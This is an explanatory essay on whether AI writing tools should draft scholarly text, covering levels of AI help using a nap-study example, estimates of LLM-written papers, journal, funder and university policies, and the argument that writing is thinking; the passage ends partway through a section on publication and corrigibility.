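# Should AI Writing Tools Be Allowed to Draft Scholarly Text?

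## What it means for a tool to draft scholarly text

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained on text and produces new text in response to instructions. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made such a model widely available, and researchers soon began using it to fix grammar, translate paragraphs or write new ones for their papers. Journals, preprint servers (sites that post papers before peer review), funders and universities disagree about whether researchers should use LLMs to draft text. One camp would reserve drafting for humans. Another would let LLMs draft text as long as a responsible author answers for it, and a third would allow this only at certain stages of the work, or for certain tasks or types of text.

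When a researcher asks an LLM for a passage, the model receives her request, along with any notes, tables or earlier sections she supplies, as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the computation until the passage is complete. The probabilities come from the model's training, first on a huge body of existing text and then on following instructions.

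The model fills in whatever the researcher leaves unspecified. If she doesn't note whether a result is surprising, the model will still present it as surprising or expected, usually following how similar papers treat such results. In the same way, it can fabricate a reference, with plausible names and a plausible title, to a work that does not exist. Many current tools let the model search the literature or run code first, which gives it better material to continue from, but it still fills in whatever is missing.

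### One table of results, five kinds of help

Suppose a researcher has tested whether a twenty-minute nap on the night shift helps hospital nurses. The nurses who napped reacted faster on a computer test but reported feeling just as sleepy as the others. They also made fewer medication errors, but errors were so rare in both groups that the difference could easily be due to chance. She now needs a discussion section, the part of a paper that interprets the results.

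At the first level, she has written the discussion and asks a tool to correct the grammar. At the second, she has written a paragraph in Portuguese and asks the tool to translate it into English. At the third, she asks for criticism, and the tool lists weaknesses, including that she never explains why the nurses felt no less sleepy. She thinks about it and adds two sentences of her own.

At the fourth level, she has only notes ("reaction time better; sleepiness same, maybe people judge own fatigue badly; errors, don't oversell") and asks the tool to write a discussion from them. At the fifth, she pastes in the table and asks for a discussion. The draft might open with the medication errors, because patient safety is a natural opening for a nursing paper, and it might explain the sleepiness result by grogginess after waking, which she had never considered. She may well agree with the whole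 draft once she reads it.

| Request | Who chose the claims | Who chose the order | Who chose the emphasis | Kind of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct my grammar | Researcher | Researcher | Researcher, if the edit stays small | Support |
| Translate my paragraph | Researcher | Researcher | Mostly the researcher; the tool picks among near-equivalents ("suggests", "indicates") | Support |
| Criticise my draft | Researcher, perhaps after second thoughts | Researcher | Researcher | Support |
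| Write it from my notes | Researcher where the notes are explicit, the tool elsewhere | The tool, unless the notes fix it | Mostly the tool | Drafting |
| Write it from the table | The tool | The tool | The tool | Drafting |

From here on, drafting means producing the first full wording of a passage, including its claims, order and emphasis. A tool has a support role when it works on text or ideas the author has already put into words, such as by correcting, translating or criticising them. The dividing line is between the third and fourth levels.

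People will disagree about the fourth level, since notes also put ideas into words. If the notes are two pages of full sentences in the right order, the tool's job is close to translation, but the researcher's scribble above leaves it nearly as much freedom as the bare table does. The fourth level still counts as drafting because the tool supplies the first full wording, which is where "maybe" becomes the stronger "suggests" or "demonstrates". The third level also becomes drafting if the researcher asks the tool to write the two missing sentences as well as point out the gap.

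Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, draws a similar distinction, using one scale for changes to a text's form and another for generating text. The scales are separate because a passage can be AI-edited and still human-authored. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026), a study of students, likewise separates asking a chatbot for preliminary content from asking it to refine existing content.

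Even the first level is less safe than it looks. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave three commercial models 86 essays that university students had written in 2021, along with an expert's feedback on each, and asked for several kinds of revision. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A grammar edit that was supposed to leave the content alone changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the premise so that it no longer supports the conclusion. The study is weak evidence on how often this happens to researchers using current models, because it used student essays and small models, and the expert feedback may have invited bigger changes than a simple request for proofreading would. But a researcher who accepts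 such an edit without reading it has let the tool choose a claim, even if she asked only for a grammar edit.

Real papers mix the levels. In *SnapJudge*, a paper on detecting machine-written mathematics, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) report that they wrote the first draft of most of the main text and had Anthropic's Claude models polish it. They wrote some passages in Chinese and had the models translate them. For the appendix, the models generated most of the first draft, which the researchers then reviewed and revised. The models' work therefore counts as support for most of the main text and as drafting for most of the appendix.

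### What a rule could restrict, and who could impose it

The strictest rule is a total ban, which would forbid the nap researcher even a grammar check. A support-only rule is the next strictest. It forbids AI to draft but lets it support her writing, so she could go as far as asking for criticism. Limits by order or by type of text are looser. A rule might demand a human-first order, in which she writes her own account before using any AI tool on it, or it might let a tool draft the methods section but not the discussion. Disclosure with accountability would allow her all five levels, provided she states which tool she used and for what, and answers for the text's accuracy, originality and honesty. The loosest option is to have no rule about AI, though the ordinary prohibitions on fabrication and plagiarism would still bind her.

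Journals, conferences and preprint servers can make any of these a condition of submission, funders a condition of a grant, and universities a condition of employment or of a degree. An institution can also target machine drafting indirectly. In October 2025 the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting unpublished review, survey and position papers in computer science, citing the amount of LLM-generated content among them (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026, *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*). The rule applies to these papers whether a person or an LLM wrote them.

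Toolmakers could limit AI drafting by building tools that cannot draft. *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) describes Nussbaum and Bekerman's "conversational companion", which starts from a human-authored draft and only diagnoses problems in it, such as a lack of coherence. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) models AI writing support on the teaching practice of university writing centres. If a tool cannot draft, nobody has to check whether its users are drafting with it, but a researcher who wants a draft can open a different tool.

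### What the tools can do in late 2026

The fifth level still assumes that a researcher already has data. A platform by Ifargan and colleagues works at roughly that level, guiding LLMs from annotated data to a complete paper. Xi (2026) reports in *Large language models (LLMs) demonstrated the ability to generate accurate research manuscripts* that the platform was reliable on simpler tasks, but human intervention remained critical as the data grew more complex.

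Other systems start much earlier, using LLM agents, programs that plan and carry out a series of steps with little or no supervision. The AI Scientist, the subject of *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), generates an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, writes the manuscript and reviews it. *PaperClaw* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that needs only a field of study to start and lets a person step in at any stage. The system in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) also starts with only a broad area and formulates the question itself. *Spark-to-Paper* (2026) packages paper generation as an add-on to an ordinary coding assistant. *ScientistCrew* (November 2026) uses a group of agents to write, check and polish the paper.

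AI systems can produce papers in large numbers. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the cost of an AI Scientist paper at about $15 and report that another system, FARS, produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

Judgments of quality depend a good deal on who makes them. *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports success on 86 of 107 research problems, and an AI reviewer rated 72.1% of the resulting papers good enough to accept.

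Human experts have been harsher. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each one. The people who had written the original papers then graded the results. The agent completed all the engineering, but the graders gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6 overall and complained of dense prose in which it was hard to tell what mattered. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers and had their own answers to compare them with, which may have lowered its scores. Newer models have since appeared, and the team plans to repeat the exercise with some of them. The complaint about the prose is still relevant, because researchers who let a tool draft a paper also let it decide which results to emphasize.

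Machine-drafted papers have passed peer review, though people have often done part of the work. The company Intology announced that the main proceedings of a leading computational linguistics conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. Scientific American noted that humans verified the results beforehand and dealt with the reviewers. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a paper accepted as a talk at the ALIFE 2026 conference after "thorough human verification and manuscript edits".

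A test by the journalist Benjamin Skuse, with the cooperation of the journal IEEE Access, shows that the label "AI-written paper" can cover both invented and real research. 林 (2026), in *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題*, reports that Skuse used free chatbots to assemble one optics manuscript about a study nobody had carried out, and had FARS run a real computational study and write it up as a second. One of the journal's checking tools flagged 12 fabricated references in the first manuscript. The editor found no fabricated references in the second, but would have rejected it for relying on unreviewed preprints. The editor also spotted nonsensical labels in its figures that the checking tools had missed.

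### How much published text is machine-written

Two methods lie behind most estimates. One counts words that became suddenly common after ChatGPT appeared, "delve" being the famous case. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied it to 1.19 million biomedical papers. Take the plain word "these". From its use in 2018–2022 they projected that it would have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025 had LLMs never existed. It appeared in 50%. Write *p* for the projected frequency, *q* for the observed one and β for the share of abstracts that an LLM touched. Then

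q = (1 − β) · p + β · p_LLM

where p_LLM is the word's frequency in LLM-touched abstracts. Nobody can observe p_LLM, but it cannot exceed 1, so β must be at least (q − p)/(1 − p). Here that is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%.

A single marker word gives only a lower bound on the share of LLM-touched papers, so Holzwarth and colleagues counted the papers containing at least one word from a large set of markers. With enough markers, nearly every LLM-touched paper contains one, and the lower bound rises to roughly the true share. They estimated that share at 89% for full papers in December 2025. In passages of equal length, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections.

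Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, tried this on full astronomy papers and found that even neutral words such as "galaxy" and "observed", which LLMs should not favour, produced an apparent LLM share of 51%. Papers have grown longer, and a longer paper is more likely to contain any given word. The figures from equal-length passages avoid this problem, so they are safer than the 89%. Saad and Ting instead counted markers per word of text and calibrated the count on 392 papers whose authors had declared LLM use. They estimate a share of 54% for 2025, never below 36% under the assumptions they tried, and 87% for the first half of 2026. The 2026 estimate depends more on the calibration, because the markers are becoming less common as authors learn to avoid them.

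These numbers include any paper whose prose shows a trace of LLM use, so a paper by an astronomer who ran one section through a grammar check is part of the 87%. Nearly all the papers in the calibration that declared LLM use listed language editing as the purpose.

Figures from before 2025 are now out of date, and most were lower bounds. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) introduced the excess-word method, and *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) concluded from a range of studies that around 10% of papers published in 2024 showed signs of LLM involvement. Using their newer method, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated the 2024 share at 31% for biomedical abstracts.

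The other method is a classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to tell human passages from machine ones. Huang and colleagues cut passages out of papers from 2019–2021, had an LLM fill each gap using the rest of the paper, and trained a classifier to tell the originals from the replacements. They set it to wrongly flag only about one human passage in 10,000, then ran it on arXiv papers. In mathematics, it flagged 23.1% of prose passages and 17.6% of proofs from August 2026, up from essentially zero before 2023.

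The choice of method matters even within one field. For computer-science abstracts from 2025, Elazar and Antoniak estimated 28.2% for review papers and 18.9% for other papers using a word-based method, and 43.3% and 23.3% using a commercial classifier.

Huang and colleagues also came closest to measuring drafting separately from support. They trained a second classifier to label text as human-written, AI-polished or AI-generated. In recent arXiv papers, it labelled up to 31.1% of passages in a month as AI-generated, and never more than 1.1% as AI-polished. They take this as a sign that people commonly go beyond polishing. That may well be right, but the 31.1% is uncertain. Their polished training examples came from a single rewriting instruction, so the classifier might label a paragraph that has gone through a tool five times as AI-generated. At their strict settings, it also labels much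 lightly polished text as human-written, so the 1.1% is surely too low. And because it uses only the finished passage, it cannot distinguish a discussion built on two pages of the researcher's own reasoning from one built on a bare table.

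## What journals, publishers, funders and universities now allow

### The first rules, 2023

Researchers began listing ChatGPT as a co-author almost as soon as it came out. Editage's *2026 AI Guidelines from JAMA* (2026), a guide from a manuscript-editing company, mentions at least four such papers from late 2022 and early 2023. In January 2023 the journal Nature responded with two rules. An LLM could not be an author, because an author has to answer for the work, and researchers who used an LLM had to say so in the paper. Springer, whose parent company also owns Nature, took the same position. In early wording preserved in *Top 100 Publishers' Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, it told authors to document LLM use in the methods section but set no limit on what the LLM could write.

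Science banned all generated text that same month, and its editors announced that they would treat violations as scientific misconduct. Read literally, the ban covered even the nap researcher's translated paragraph, since the tool would produce the English wording. The ban lasted about ten months, until November 2023, when Science began to accept AI-assisted text from authors who declared the tool in their cover letter and in the paper.

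By then, the usual policy was to allow AI use if authors disclosed it. A 2023 Nature survey had found that nearly 30% of more than 1,600 scientists used generative AI to help write manuscripts, so a ban would have affected many researchers. Sakhnovsky cites that survey in *Can JAMA Network Authors Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Content?* and says that authors in the JAMA Network, the family of medical journals around JAMA, can do so if they are open about it. In its *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), the European Association of Science Editors (EASE) advised journals on where authors should declare AI use and urged them to monitor and report how well authors complied.

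### Rules that let a tool draft

Many medical journals follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In January 2026 the committee expanded its guidance on AI into a new Section V (ICMJE, 2026). Journals should now ask authors at submission whether they used AI tools to help produce the work. Those who did should describe how in the cover letter and, where appropriate, in the paper. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which opens the section, adds that they should name the tool and its purpose.

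ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* rules out chatbots as authors because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. Human authors are responsible for all of the work and should "carefully review and edit the AI-generated content", make sure it contains no plagiarism, attribute every quotation, and never cite AI output as a primary source.

Section V of the ICMJE recommendations does not forbid drafting with AI, and its instruction to edit AI-generated content would make little sense if it did. A researcher could give a tool her table, have it write the discussion section, check and correct the text, and submit it, as long as she disclosed what she had done. If she did not disclose it, the journal could demand a correction and, "in some circumstances" that ICMJE does not specify, treat the omission as misconduct.

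The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals on handling misconduct. Nair, writing for the editing company Enago, reports that in August 2025 COPE added undisclosed AI involvement to its grounds for retraction, alongside identity theft and paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers). A journal could therefore retract a paper for undisclosed AI use even if every sentence in it is correct.

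In 2026, PLOS, a non-profit publisher of open-access journals, revised its AI policy, which now explicitly states that AI tools "may be used to support development or revision" of a submission. The older text on PLOS pages only told authors to report what AI had contributed. The new policy appears in PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice* and covers all its journals. PLOS said in *Research integrity and publication ethics* that it revised the policy because researchers need clear guidance on which uses are acceptable and which to disclose. *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026) presented the changes to that journal's authors on 2 December.

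Both versions require every statement of a hypothesis, interpretation, conclusion or limitation to represent "the authors' own ideas". This condition matters more for drafting than the permission does. The older version applied it to text that an LLM had helped generate, and the new one applies it whether or not the authors used AI.

The draft attributed the nurses' unchanged sleepiness to grogginess after waking, an explanation the researcher had never thought of. If she looks up the literature on waking from short naps and comes to believe the explanation, PLOS does not settle whether it is now her own idea. A strict reading of the condition would almost never allow a tool to write a discussion section from bare results, while under a loose reading any author who agrees with the draft has met it.

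The AI policy of *Integrative and Comparative Biology* (ICB), an Oxford University Press journal, lists "drafting text" among the allowable uses, along with synthesizing literature and editing for clarity. The policy still awaits final approval. ICMJE and PLOS also permit drafting, but without using the word. Under ICB's policy, authors remain responsible for interpreting data and drawing conclusions. A tool could therefore write up the nap researcher's notes, but she would have to decide what the results mean before the draft, or at least independently of it. Editors and reviewers judge whether the use she declares was appropriate, and the journal may ask for her prompts and the tool's output.

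The journal is unenthusiastic about generative AI. It opens its policy page by quoting a survey respondent who called the technology a "mediocrity generator", and it reminds authors that readers want to hear about the work in the author's own voice.

Elsevier, one of the largest publishers, is harder to classify. Zhang (2026), in *Updated generative AI policies for journals*, introduced its revised rules in August under a heading that welcomes authors to use AI. Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals* lets authors use a tool to summarize literature, generate ideas, organize content and improve language. But the attached FAQ calls the permitted use "limited, supportive", and its example of language help is about text the authors wrote. Its example of misuse is generating sections "without genuine intellectual contribution from the author".

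A discussion section that a tool writes from the researcher's notes falls between those two examples, because she supplied the notes but did not write the text. Elsevier would probably accept it, since it tells authors to edit and adapt all AI-generated material thoroughly, which implies that they may use some. It also advises them to keep prompts, outputs and tracked changes in case an editor asks how the text was written.

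Springer Nature, which publishes Nature and the Springer journals, has since added an exemption to its early rule: authors need not declare "AI assisted copy editing", meaning improvements to the readability, style, grammar or spelling of text that humans wrote. The exemption does not cover "autonomous content creation". This distinction between support and drafting determines only what authors must declare, not what they may do.

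### The JAMA Network splits the question by type of text

The JAMA Network updated its rules on 10 August 2026, and RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) lists them. Grammar and spelling checks need no disclosure. Authors may use AI for manuscript preparation, literature searches and translation if they disclose this in the acknowledgments, giving the tool's name, version and manufacturer, the dates of use, and where and how they used it. They must also confirm that they take full responsibility for the result.

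The remaining uses on the list are banned even if disclosed. Authors may not use AI to draft opinion articles, letters to the editor or online comments, to generate or format references, or to answer reviewers and editors. So if another team criticized the nap study in a letter to the journal, the researcher would have to write her published reply without AI, even if she had used AI to help with the original article.

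The available accounts of the JAMA Network's guidance differ in tone on how much of a research article a tool may write. RheumNow describes AI as a permitted "research and drafting aid". Editage describes the permitted text work as translating, rewriting for clarity and formatting, and tells its readers to resist having a tool generate chunks of text. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) reproduces a passage from the guidance itself that holds authors responsible for all content, "whether AI generated or assisted or produced solely by humans". That wording suggests the network expects and accepts some generated text in research papers.

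The editors had a separate reason for each of the two main prohibitions. They had been receiving more papers with inaccurate or non-existent references. Some of these references combined real researchers' names with the titles of papers that don't exist. The editors had also seen a surge of opinion pieces and letters, often from people with no expertise in the topic, and presumed that AI had helped draft them.

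These reasons support different kinds of rule. Fabricated references are errors that someone can fix by looking up every reference. The network banned the practice anyway, presumably because too many authors weren't checking. The restriction on opinion pieces would apply even if the tools never made a mistake, because such pieces, according to Editage, must represent the author's own reasoning, and a machine-written letter doesn't.

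The third complaint was that authors rarely disclosed AI use. Some feared editors would hold it against them, and others did not know what to declare.

### Rules that forbid drafting, and some that forbid polishing

Several Chinese journals published rules in the summer of 2026 that limit AI to a supporting role. Yue (2026) reports in *多家期刊发布AI使用规范* that *Consumer Economics* (消费经济) reserves the research design, theoretical views, argument, data analysis and conclusions for the author. Authors may use AI only to search literature, proofread, format and polish, and must declare all such use. *Vocational and Technical Education* (职业技术教育) refuses manuscripts that consist mainly of generated content, and does not let a tool take over writing the main content or interpreting the results. The *Journal of Guangdong University of Finance and Economics* forbids AI to "lead" the generation of core content,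 which is a slightly weaker rule because an author could argue that the tool only assisted.

In October other journals closed the door on polishing too. Zhong (2026), in *多家期刊拒绝人工智能参与撰写稿件，润色也不行*, describes three announcements:

- *Mount Wutai Research* (五台山研究) rejects any manuscript that AI has generated, rewritten, polished or translated, and may refuse the author's later submissions. Its editors had found empty and repetitive prose in some manuscripts, and in the worst cases altered quotations, invented sources and made-up historical facts.
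- The three journals of Shenyang Normal University, one of them for natural science, have stopped accepting AI-written or AI-polished work for the time being. They blame a growing number of undeclared cases that interfere with reviewers' judgment.
- *Youth Journal* (青年学报) made similar complaints and added an argument of principle, that a view cannot be separated from the words that express it.

Most of these reasons justify only part of what the bans forbid. Invented sources are a good reason to reject a paper, and perhaps to forbid drafting, but a poor reason to forbid grammar edits, which seldom affect sources. The argument from *Youth Journal* does cover grammar edits. If changing the words always changes the thought a little, a tool that polishes a paragraph has contributed to its content. The self-driving-car essay, where a grammar edit reversed one of the student's premises, is a small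 example. But the argument would apply equally to human copy-editors, whom journals have long employed.

*Youth Journal* also admits that available detection methods are imperfect and that it cannot fully screen submissions or even articles it has already published. Its ban therefore relies mostly on authors' honesty.

These few journals do not represent Chinese publishing as a whole. Zhong notes that other journals had earlier refused papers whose structure, core views and main content came from AI, while still allowing AI to be used for polishing.

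The closest English-language counterpart is the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science (BJPS). In its policy of 7 October, BJPS (2026) "strongly discourages" authors from using AI to produce arguments, proofs, examples or summaries of other people's work. It also discourages using AI to improve readability or organization, because editors and referees would rather see the author's own phrasing. The policy doesn't ban these uses outright, but the more AI has influenced a paper, the more likely the editors are to desk-reject it (turn it down without sending it to referees).

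The editors regard philosophy as something people do for people, with the aim of understanding and not just of producing true statements. They also think that being too strict is less risky than being too permissive while the discipline is divided and the tools keep changing. Fabricated references have little to do with their reasons. They expect to revise the policy. For now, authors may use AI to compile a preliminary reading list, and perhaps to write code for formal models.

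Other journals discourage drafting with AI but place few limits on language help. The journal Planetary Research, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, strongly advises against using AI for any writing task beyond language improvement. It does not ask authors to declare language improvement, which it says includes translation and significant changes to a text's tone and form.

| Rule-maker | Drafting an article | Polishing the author's own text | What authors must declare |
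|---|---|---|---|
| ICB (policy awaiting approval) | Yes, by name | Yes | All generative AI use |
| ICMJE | Not forbidden | Not forbidden | AI use in producing the work |
| PLOS | Yes, if the ideas are the authors' own | Yes | Generated or revised content, but not language improvement |
| Elsevier | Unclear; not without a genuine contribution from the author | Yes | All but basic grammar, spelling and punctuation checks |
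| JAMA Network | Apparently yes for research articles; no for opinion, letters and comments | Yes | All but grammar and spelling checks |
| Planetary Research | Strongly discouraged | Yes | Not language improvement |
| *Consumer Economics* | No | Yes | All use |
| BJPS | Strongly discouraged, with a risk of desk rejection | The same | All use, with exact prompts for anything beyond translation |
| *Mount Wutai Research* | No | No | Nothing, since it permits no use |

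### Funders and universities

The European Commission's living guidelines on generative AI in research, first published in March 2024, are advisory, but journals do use them. Open Library of Humanities' *AI policy* cites them when it holds researchers accountable for AI-assisted content. The Commission asks researchers to be open about "substantial" use, such as interpreting data, reviewing literature or developing hypotheses. Using a tool as a basic writing aid does not count as substantial. The guidelines neither ban drafting nor list it as an example of substantial use, but a tool that writes the nap study's discussion from a bare table is interpreting data, so the researcher should declare its use.

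The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has one of the strictest rules on AI use in applications among large funders. Since September 2025, it has not considered an application to be the applicant's original ideas if AI "substantially developed" the whole or any section. It also limits each lead researcher to six applications a year, a cap introduced after one person submitted more than 40 in a single round. If NIH discovers such AI use after making an award, it can refer the case for a misconduct investigation and end the grant. NIH allows AI help with limited aspects of an application, but its notice does not define "substantially".

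Other funders have relied on disclosure or on holding applicants responsible. In September 2023, a group of British funders agreed that applicants should acknowledge any generative AI output in their applications. That December, the US National Science Foundation merely encouraged applicants to describe their use. The European Research Council said the same month that applicants who use AI to brainstorm, translate or summarize still bear full and sole responsibility as authors.

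NIH has a reason to be stricter that does not apply to journals. A grant application has few results to check, so reviewers rely heavily on the text to judge whether the applicant has thought the project through.

Universities have a different concern, because a thesis is supposed to show what the candidate can do. In guidance from 2023, the University of Toronto's graduate school requires students to get written approval from their supervisor and committee before using generative AI to research or write a thesis. Permission to draft with a tool can therefore differ between doctoral students in the same department. ETH Zurich has students sign a declaration with each paper or thesis they write during their studies, stating that they used no generative AI, that they used and cited it, or that they used it and agreed with their supervisor not to cite it. In the last case, a reader of the thesis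 may learn nothing about the tool.

### How to declare what the tool did

A disclosure statement can follow a publisher's template without showing how much an AI tool changed the text. In Elsevier's template, authors name the tool, give a reason for using it, and confirm that they reviewed the output and take full responsibility. An author could give the reason as "to improve readability" whether the tool moved two commas or rewrote every sentence.

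Several schemes aim to standardize how authors and publishers describe AI use. In 2025 STM, the trade association of scholarly publishers, recommended a classification of the ways authors use AI in preparing manuscripts, so that publishers could set their own rules for shared categories. The same year, Suchikova and colleagues published the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy (GAIDeT), in which authors name the tool they used and pick the tasks they delegated to it from a list that runs from forming ideas to editing. Writing new text, proofreading and translating are separate tasks, so readers can tell whether the tool drafted text or only supported the writing.

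ICB uses another scheme, the Artificial Intelligence Disclosure (AID) Framework, which sorts AI use under headings such as "Conceptualization" and "Data Analysis". In the sample statement on its policy page, ChatGPT revised the research questions, wrote the first draft of a survey, and suggested sentence-level revisions and metaphors for the literature review. A one-line statement about "language support" would have left out the work on the research questions and survey, which probably shaped the study more than the metaphors did.

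BJPS requires authors who have used AI for anything more complex than translation to report the tool, the dates and the exact prompts, so that readers can reconstruct the steps.

None of these schemes requires authors to record which ideas they took from the tool. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, objects that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, and proposes a short record that researchers keep during the work. In the nap study, such a record could show that the grogginess explanation came from the tool and that the researcher looked into it before adopting it, which a disclosure like "An LLM drafted the discussion" would not show.

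### Where the rules agree and where they collide

The rules hardly differ on authorship. *PLOS ONE's AI Policy*, a guide by Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks, reports that none of the 49 policies the company examined lets AI be an author. Nearly all rules also hold human authors responsible for errors, including those the tool makes, and rules that permit AI usually require authors to disclose at least some uses.

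MedBound Times' *No AI Authors, No Fake Citations* covers an international panel's audit of 15 large publishers, released in March 2026. The panel found that the publishers broadly agreed on principles but contradicted one another in practice. Some journals require authors to disclose every prompt and software version, while others ask for little more than honesty.

Rules on translation vary widely. Suppose a researcher writes her paper in Portuguese, has a tool translate it, and checks the English herself. Planetary Research does not require her to mention the tool. PLOS recommends that she mention it but does not strictly require it, according to Manusights. Cambridge University Press' *Preparing your materials* requires a declaration, as do the JAMA Network, BJPS and Elsevier. Elsevier also says that someone who knows both languages and the science should check the translation. *Mount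 Wutai Research* would reject the paper and might refuse her next one.

Rules on references vary in a similar way. The JAMA Network forbids using AI even to format them, and the March panel also advised against using it to generate them. Elsevier lets AI tools suggest sources and has authors declare any AI they used to select, generate or edit references. *Consumer Economics* counts literature searching as a peripheral task that AI may do. Polar Research's *LLMs (such as ChatGPT) and other artificial intelligence tools* focuses on whether the references are real. If reviewers find invented references, the journal permanently rejects the paper unless the authors can show that the works exist.

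The rules differ on which parts of research are central. Elsevier lists summarizing the literature as an appropriate use of AI, but BJPS lists it among the uses that can get a paper desk-rejected. *Consumer Economics* reserves data analysis for the author, while some of the other Chinese journals in Zhong's account class it as a non-core task that AI may help with. This partly reflects the fields involved, since a philosopher's account of what others have argued is often part of the argument.

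Differences between journals' policies cause trouble when a paper moves to another journal after a rejection. An author can revise the disclosure statement to suit the next journal, but if that journal forbids the way she produced the text, she has to write it again or submit it somewhere else.

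## The case for reserving drafting for human authors

Some of the reasons journals give for restricting AI, such as invented references, would no longer apply if the tools stopped making mistakes. The more durable argument is that a researcher and her readers lose something when she doesn't write her own discussion section, even if the tool makes no mistakes.

Those who would reserve drafting for human authors disagree about what else to prohibit. A few want no AI at all. The Canadian Journal for the Academic Mind's *Policy on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) bars authors from relying on such tools for any purpose, and *Mount Wutai Research* has the same position. More hold the support-only position. The psychologists Bietti and Bangerter (2026), in *Will the widespread use of large language models in scientific writing*, warn against outsourcing writing but accept LLMs for editing,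 translation and brainstorming, provided that people do the reasoning, interpretation and argument. The difference matters because some arguments against AI drafting apply equally to AI polishing, which most of this camp would like to keep.

### Composing as a way of finding out what one thinks

"Writing is thinking", a June 2025 editorial in Nature Reviews Bioengineering, argues that writing makes people think in a structured, deliberate way, and that researchers work out their main message by writing up years of data. It then asks whose thoughts the reader of an LLM-written paper is reading. The editorial accepts using LLMs to correct grammar, search the literature or brainstorm, but is concerned about handing over all of the writing. The evidence it cites is thin because it comes from research on handwriting, which has little bearing on the difference between typing a paper and having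 a machine write it.

McCloskey (1985), in *Economical Writing*, had made a sharper version of the claim forty years earlier, against fellow economists who thought of style as decoration. A production function gives the output that a set of inputs yields. If getting results and writing them up were separate jobs, the production function for scholarship would be a sum:

scholarship = f(getting results) + g(writing them up)

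If a paper's content and expression were separate, a scholar could hand the expression to somebody else without affecting the content. McCloskey (1987) denied that they are separate, comparing them in *The Writing of Economics* to the yolk and white of a scrambled egg. Scholars do not learn the details of an argument until they write it up in detail, and the details often expose a flaw in the fundamentals.

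The nap researcher's note, "maybe people judge own fatigue badly", looks like a neat explanation of why the nurses who napped felt no less sleepy. When she writes it out, she has to deal with an awkward consequence that is easy to miss in a six-word note. If nurses can't judge their own fatigue, the sleepiness questionnaire was a poor measure to begin with, and her study has one fewer informative outcome than she thought.

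O'Sullivan's essay *Writing is thinking*, which has the same title as the editorial, explains what is lost when a tool does the drafting. A hunch can be put into words in thousands of ways, many of which contradict one another, and an author discovers which of them she can defend by writing. An LLM gives her one version, and she can't know whether she would have arrived at it herself because she skipped the process that would have told her.

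As premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

1. Before writing a passage, a researcher usually has a rough idea that fits many incompatible claims.
2. Writing the passage forces her to choose among them and shows her gaps she had not seen.
3. If a tool writes the draft, she receives one version and never makes those choices.
4. Reading and correcting that version does not make up for the loss.
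5. So a researcher who lets a tool draft understands her own work less well than she would have.

Kirov, Marinchev and colleagues (2026) argue in *From prohibition to integration* that researchers have defined the problem, chosen the methods and interpreted the evidence before they start to write, and that the manuscript "records this process; it does not constitute it". That seems right for most methods sections, but it is much less convincing for discussion sections, because researchers often haven't finished interpreting the evidence when they start writing them.

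Dictation looks like another counterexample, since Milton dictated *Paradise Lost* and nobody doubts that he composed it. O'Sullivan replies that a dictating author still forms the sentences, hears them and revises them, and that Henry James's style changed when he began dictating, which suggests that how people compose affects what they think. But if speaking is enough, a lab meeting might work as well, a possibility the science writer Tim Requarth considers in The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind*. The benefit may come from putting a vague idea into any form that people can inspect and challenge. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed their ideas on long walks together. The nap researcher could discover the problem with her questionnaire when she sketches how fatigue, reaction time and reported sleepiness affect one another, or when a colleague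 asks about it over lunch.

She could also discover it while revising a machine's draft. McCloskey remarked that most advice about writing is really advice about rewriting, which suggests that not all the thinking happens in the first draft. This weakens premise 4 the most. O'Sullivan may be right that thinking is never complete before the words are found, but it doesn't follow that the author must find all of them first.

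The economic historian Johan Fourie concludes that writing can contribute to thinking without being identical to it. The question is then whether the gains from delegating prose outweigh the losses. Requarth points out that nobody has direct evidence on this for working scientists. The replies do not refute the more modest claim that drafting is a dependable occasion for thinking a result through, and that a busy researcher who skips it may not arrange another.

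### Publishing in order to be corrected

Thomas Basbøll (2026), who coaches academic writers, argues in *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* that academic publication matters because it exposes work to qualified critics, which makes researchers "corrigible". Papers explain how the authors got their result, and not just what it was, so that someone who uses the same methods can notice a mistake. The usual view is that publication serves to circulate results, but Basbøll thinks good ideas get around anyway, through working papers, seminars, conference talks and emails.

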